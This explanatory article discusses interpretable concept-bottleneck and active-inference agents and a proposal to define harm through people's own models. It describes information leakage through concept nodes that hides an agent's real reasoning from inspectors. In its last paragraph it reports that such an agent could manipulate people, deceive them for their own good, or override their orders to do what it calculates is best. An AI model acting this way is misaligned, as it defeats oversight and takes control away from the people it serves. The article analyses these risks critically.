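Designers can round each value to 0 or 1, so that 0.8 and 0.9 both become 1. Rounding often reduces accuracy, and a large set of nodes can still carry hidden information in its pattern of errors. This leakage is likely to be worst when the list of concepts leaves out something the task requires. Adding the missing concept (here, the ball's speed) removes much of the advantage that leakage gives during training.

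SCoBots mostly avoid this problem. They calculate distances and speeds with fixed formulas, so training can't give those numbers a second meaning. They also keep object detection separate from policy training and leave out the extra unnamed channel that some earlier concept-bottleneck agents have. But the main tests took the objects from the game's memory, and a detector trained jointly with the policy on images could leak extra information through its outputs.

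The Pong fault arose because the agent used the opponent's height as a substitute for the ball's height. The value for the opponent's height was accurate and correctly labelled, so reading the policy can expose this kind of substitution. With leakage, however, the policy looks sensible to a reader, and only a test that varies the hidden information would reveal the problem.

### Could people read an agent's preferences?

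Da Costa and colleagues hope that explicit structure will eventually have uses beyond helping engineers with individual faults. In active inference, the model that guides an agent's actions describes both how the world is and how the agent prefers it to be. If the model consists of readable parts, a person could in principle inspect those preferences. An agent that can learn the structure of its world could also learn the models that guide the people around it, and therefore their preferences. Da Costa and colleagues want the agent to then act on those people's preferences.

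They define well-being and harm by how well a person's experiences, d, fit that person's own model:

well-being = log P(d) = −harm

With natural logarithms, an experience with a probability of 0.9 under the person's model has a harm of about 0.1, while one with a probability of 0.01 has a harm of about 4.6. The agent would choose actions that minimise the sum of risk and ambiguity. Risk is the gap between the harm it predicts and the low level of harm it prefers. Ambiguity measures how little it would learn about the harm from its observations. To reduce ambiguity, it might ask a person a question before acting. Da Costa and colleagues use this formula to sketch a version of Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, that a robot may not harm a human being or allow one to come to harm.

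One objection to the definition of harm is that people expect some things they don't want. Someone in constant pain may give another painful day a probability of 0.9, and a wonderful surprise is improbable by definition. Da Costa and colleagues would reply that the relevant model describes how things ideally should be. Readers would then need to know which probabilities express wishes and which express forecasts, but the formula for well-being uses P for both.

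Learning preferences from behaviour is hard for a related reason. A person who walks past a café may not want coffee or may believe the café is closed, and the walk alone doesn't show which. The agent could simplify the problem by assuming that other people's models are the same as its own, but Da Costa and colleagues want it to handle models with different structures. They point out that researchers in computational psychiatry already choose the model that best explains a patient's decisions. But according to their review, earlier systems that infer other agents' mental states or goals assume that the structure of those agents' models is known.

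They describe this part of their work as conceptual and say that the ability to represent agents with different models "remains to be developed". The agents they cite as evidence, AXIOM and those based on theory-based reinforcement learning, learned readable models of small games, but those results didn't involve learning what a person wants. AXIOM's planning formula is explicit, but the game supplies the points, so AXIOM's success doesn't show whether people could find and read preferences that an agent had learned for itself.

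Da Costa and colleagues also accept that understanding people doesn't make an agent safe. It could use its knowledge of their preferences to manipulate them, and even a well-meaning agent might deceive someone for their own good. An agent that follows the paper's version of the first law would do what it calculated to be best for people even if they ordered it not to. The researchers therefore suggest limiting what such agents can do until the agents understand what is good for people better than people do. To judge when an agent has reached that point, someone would have to check its estimates of harm.
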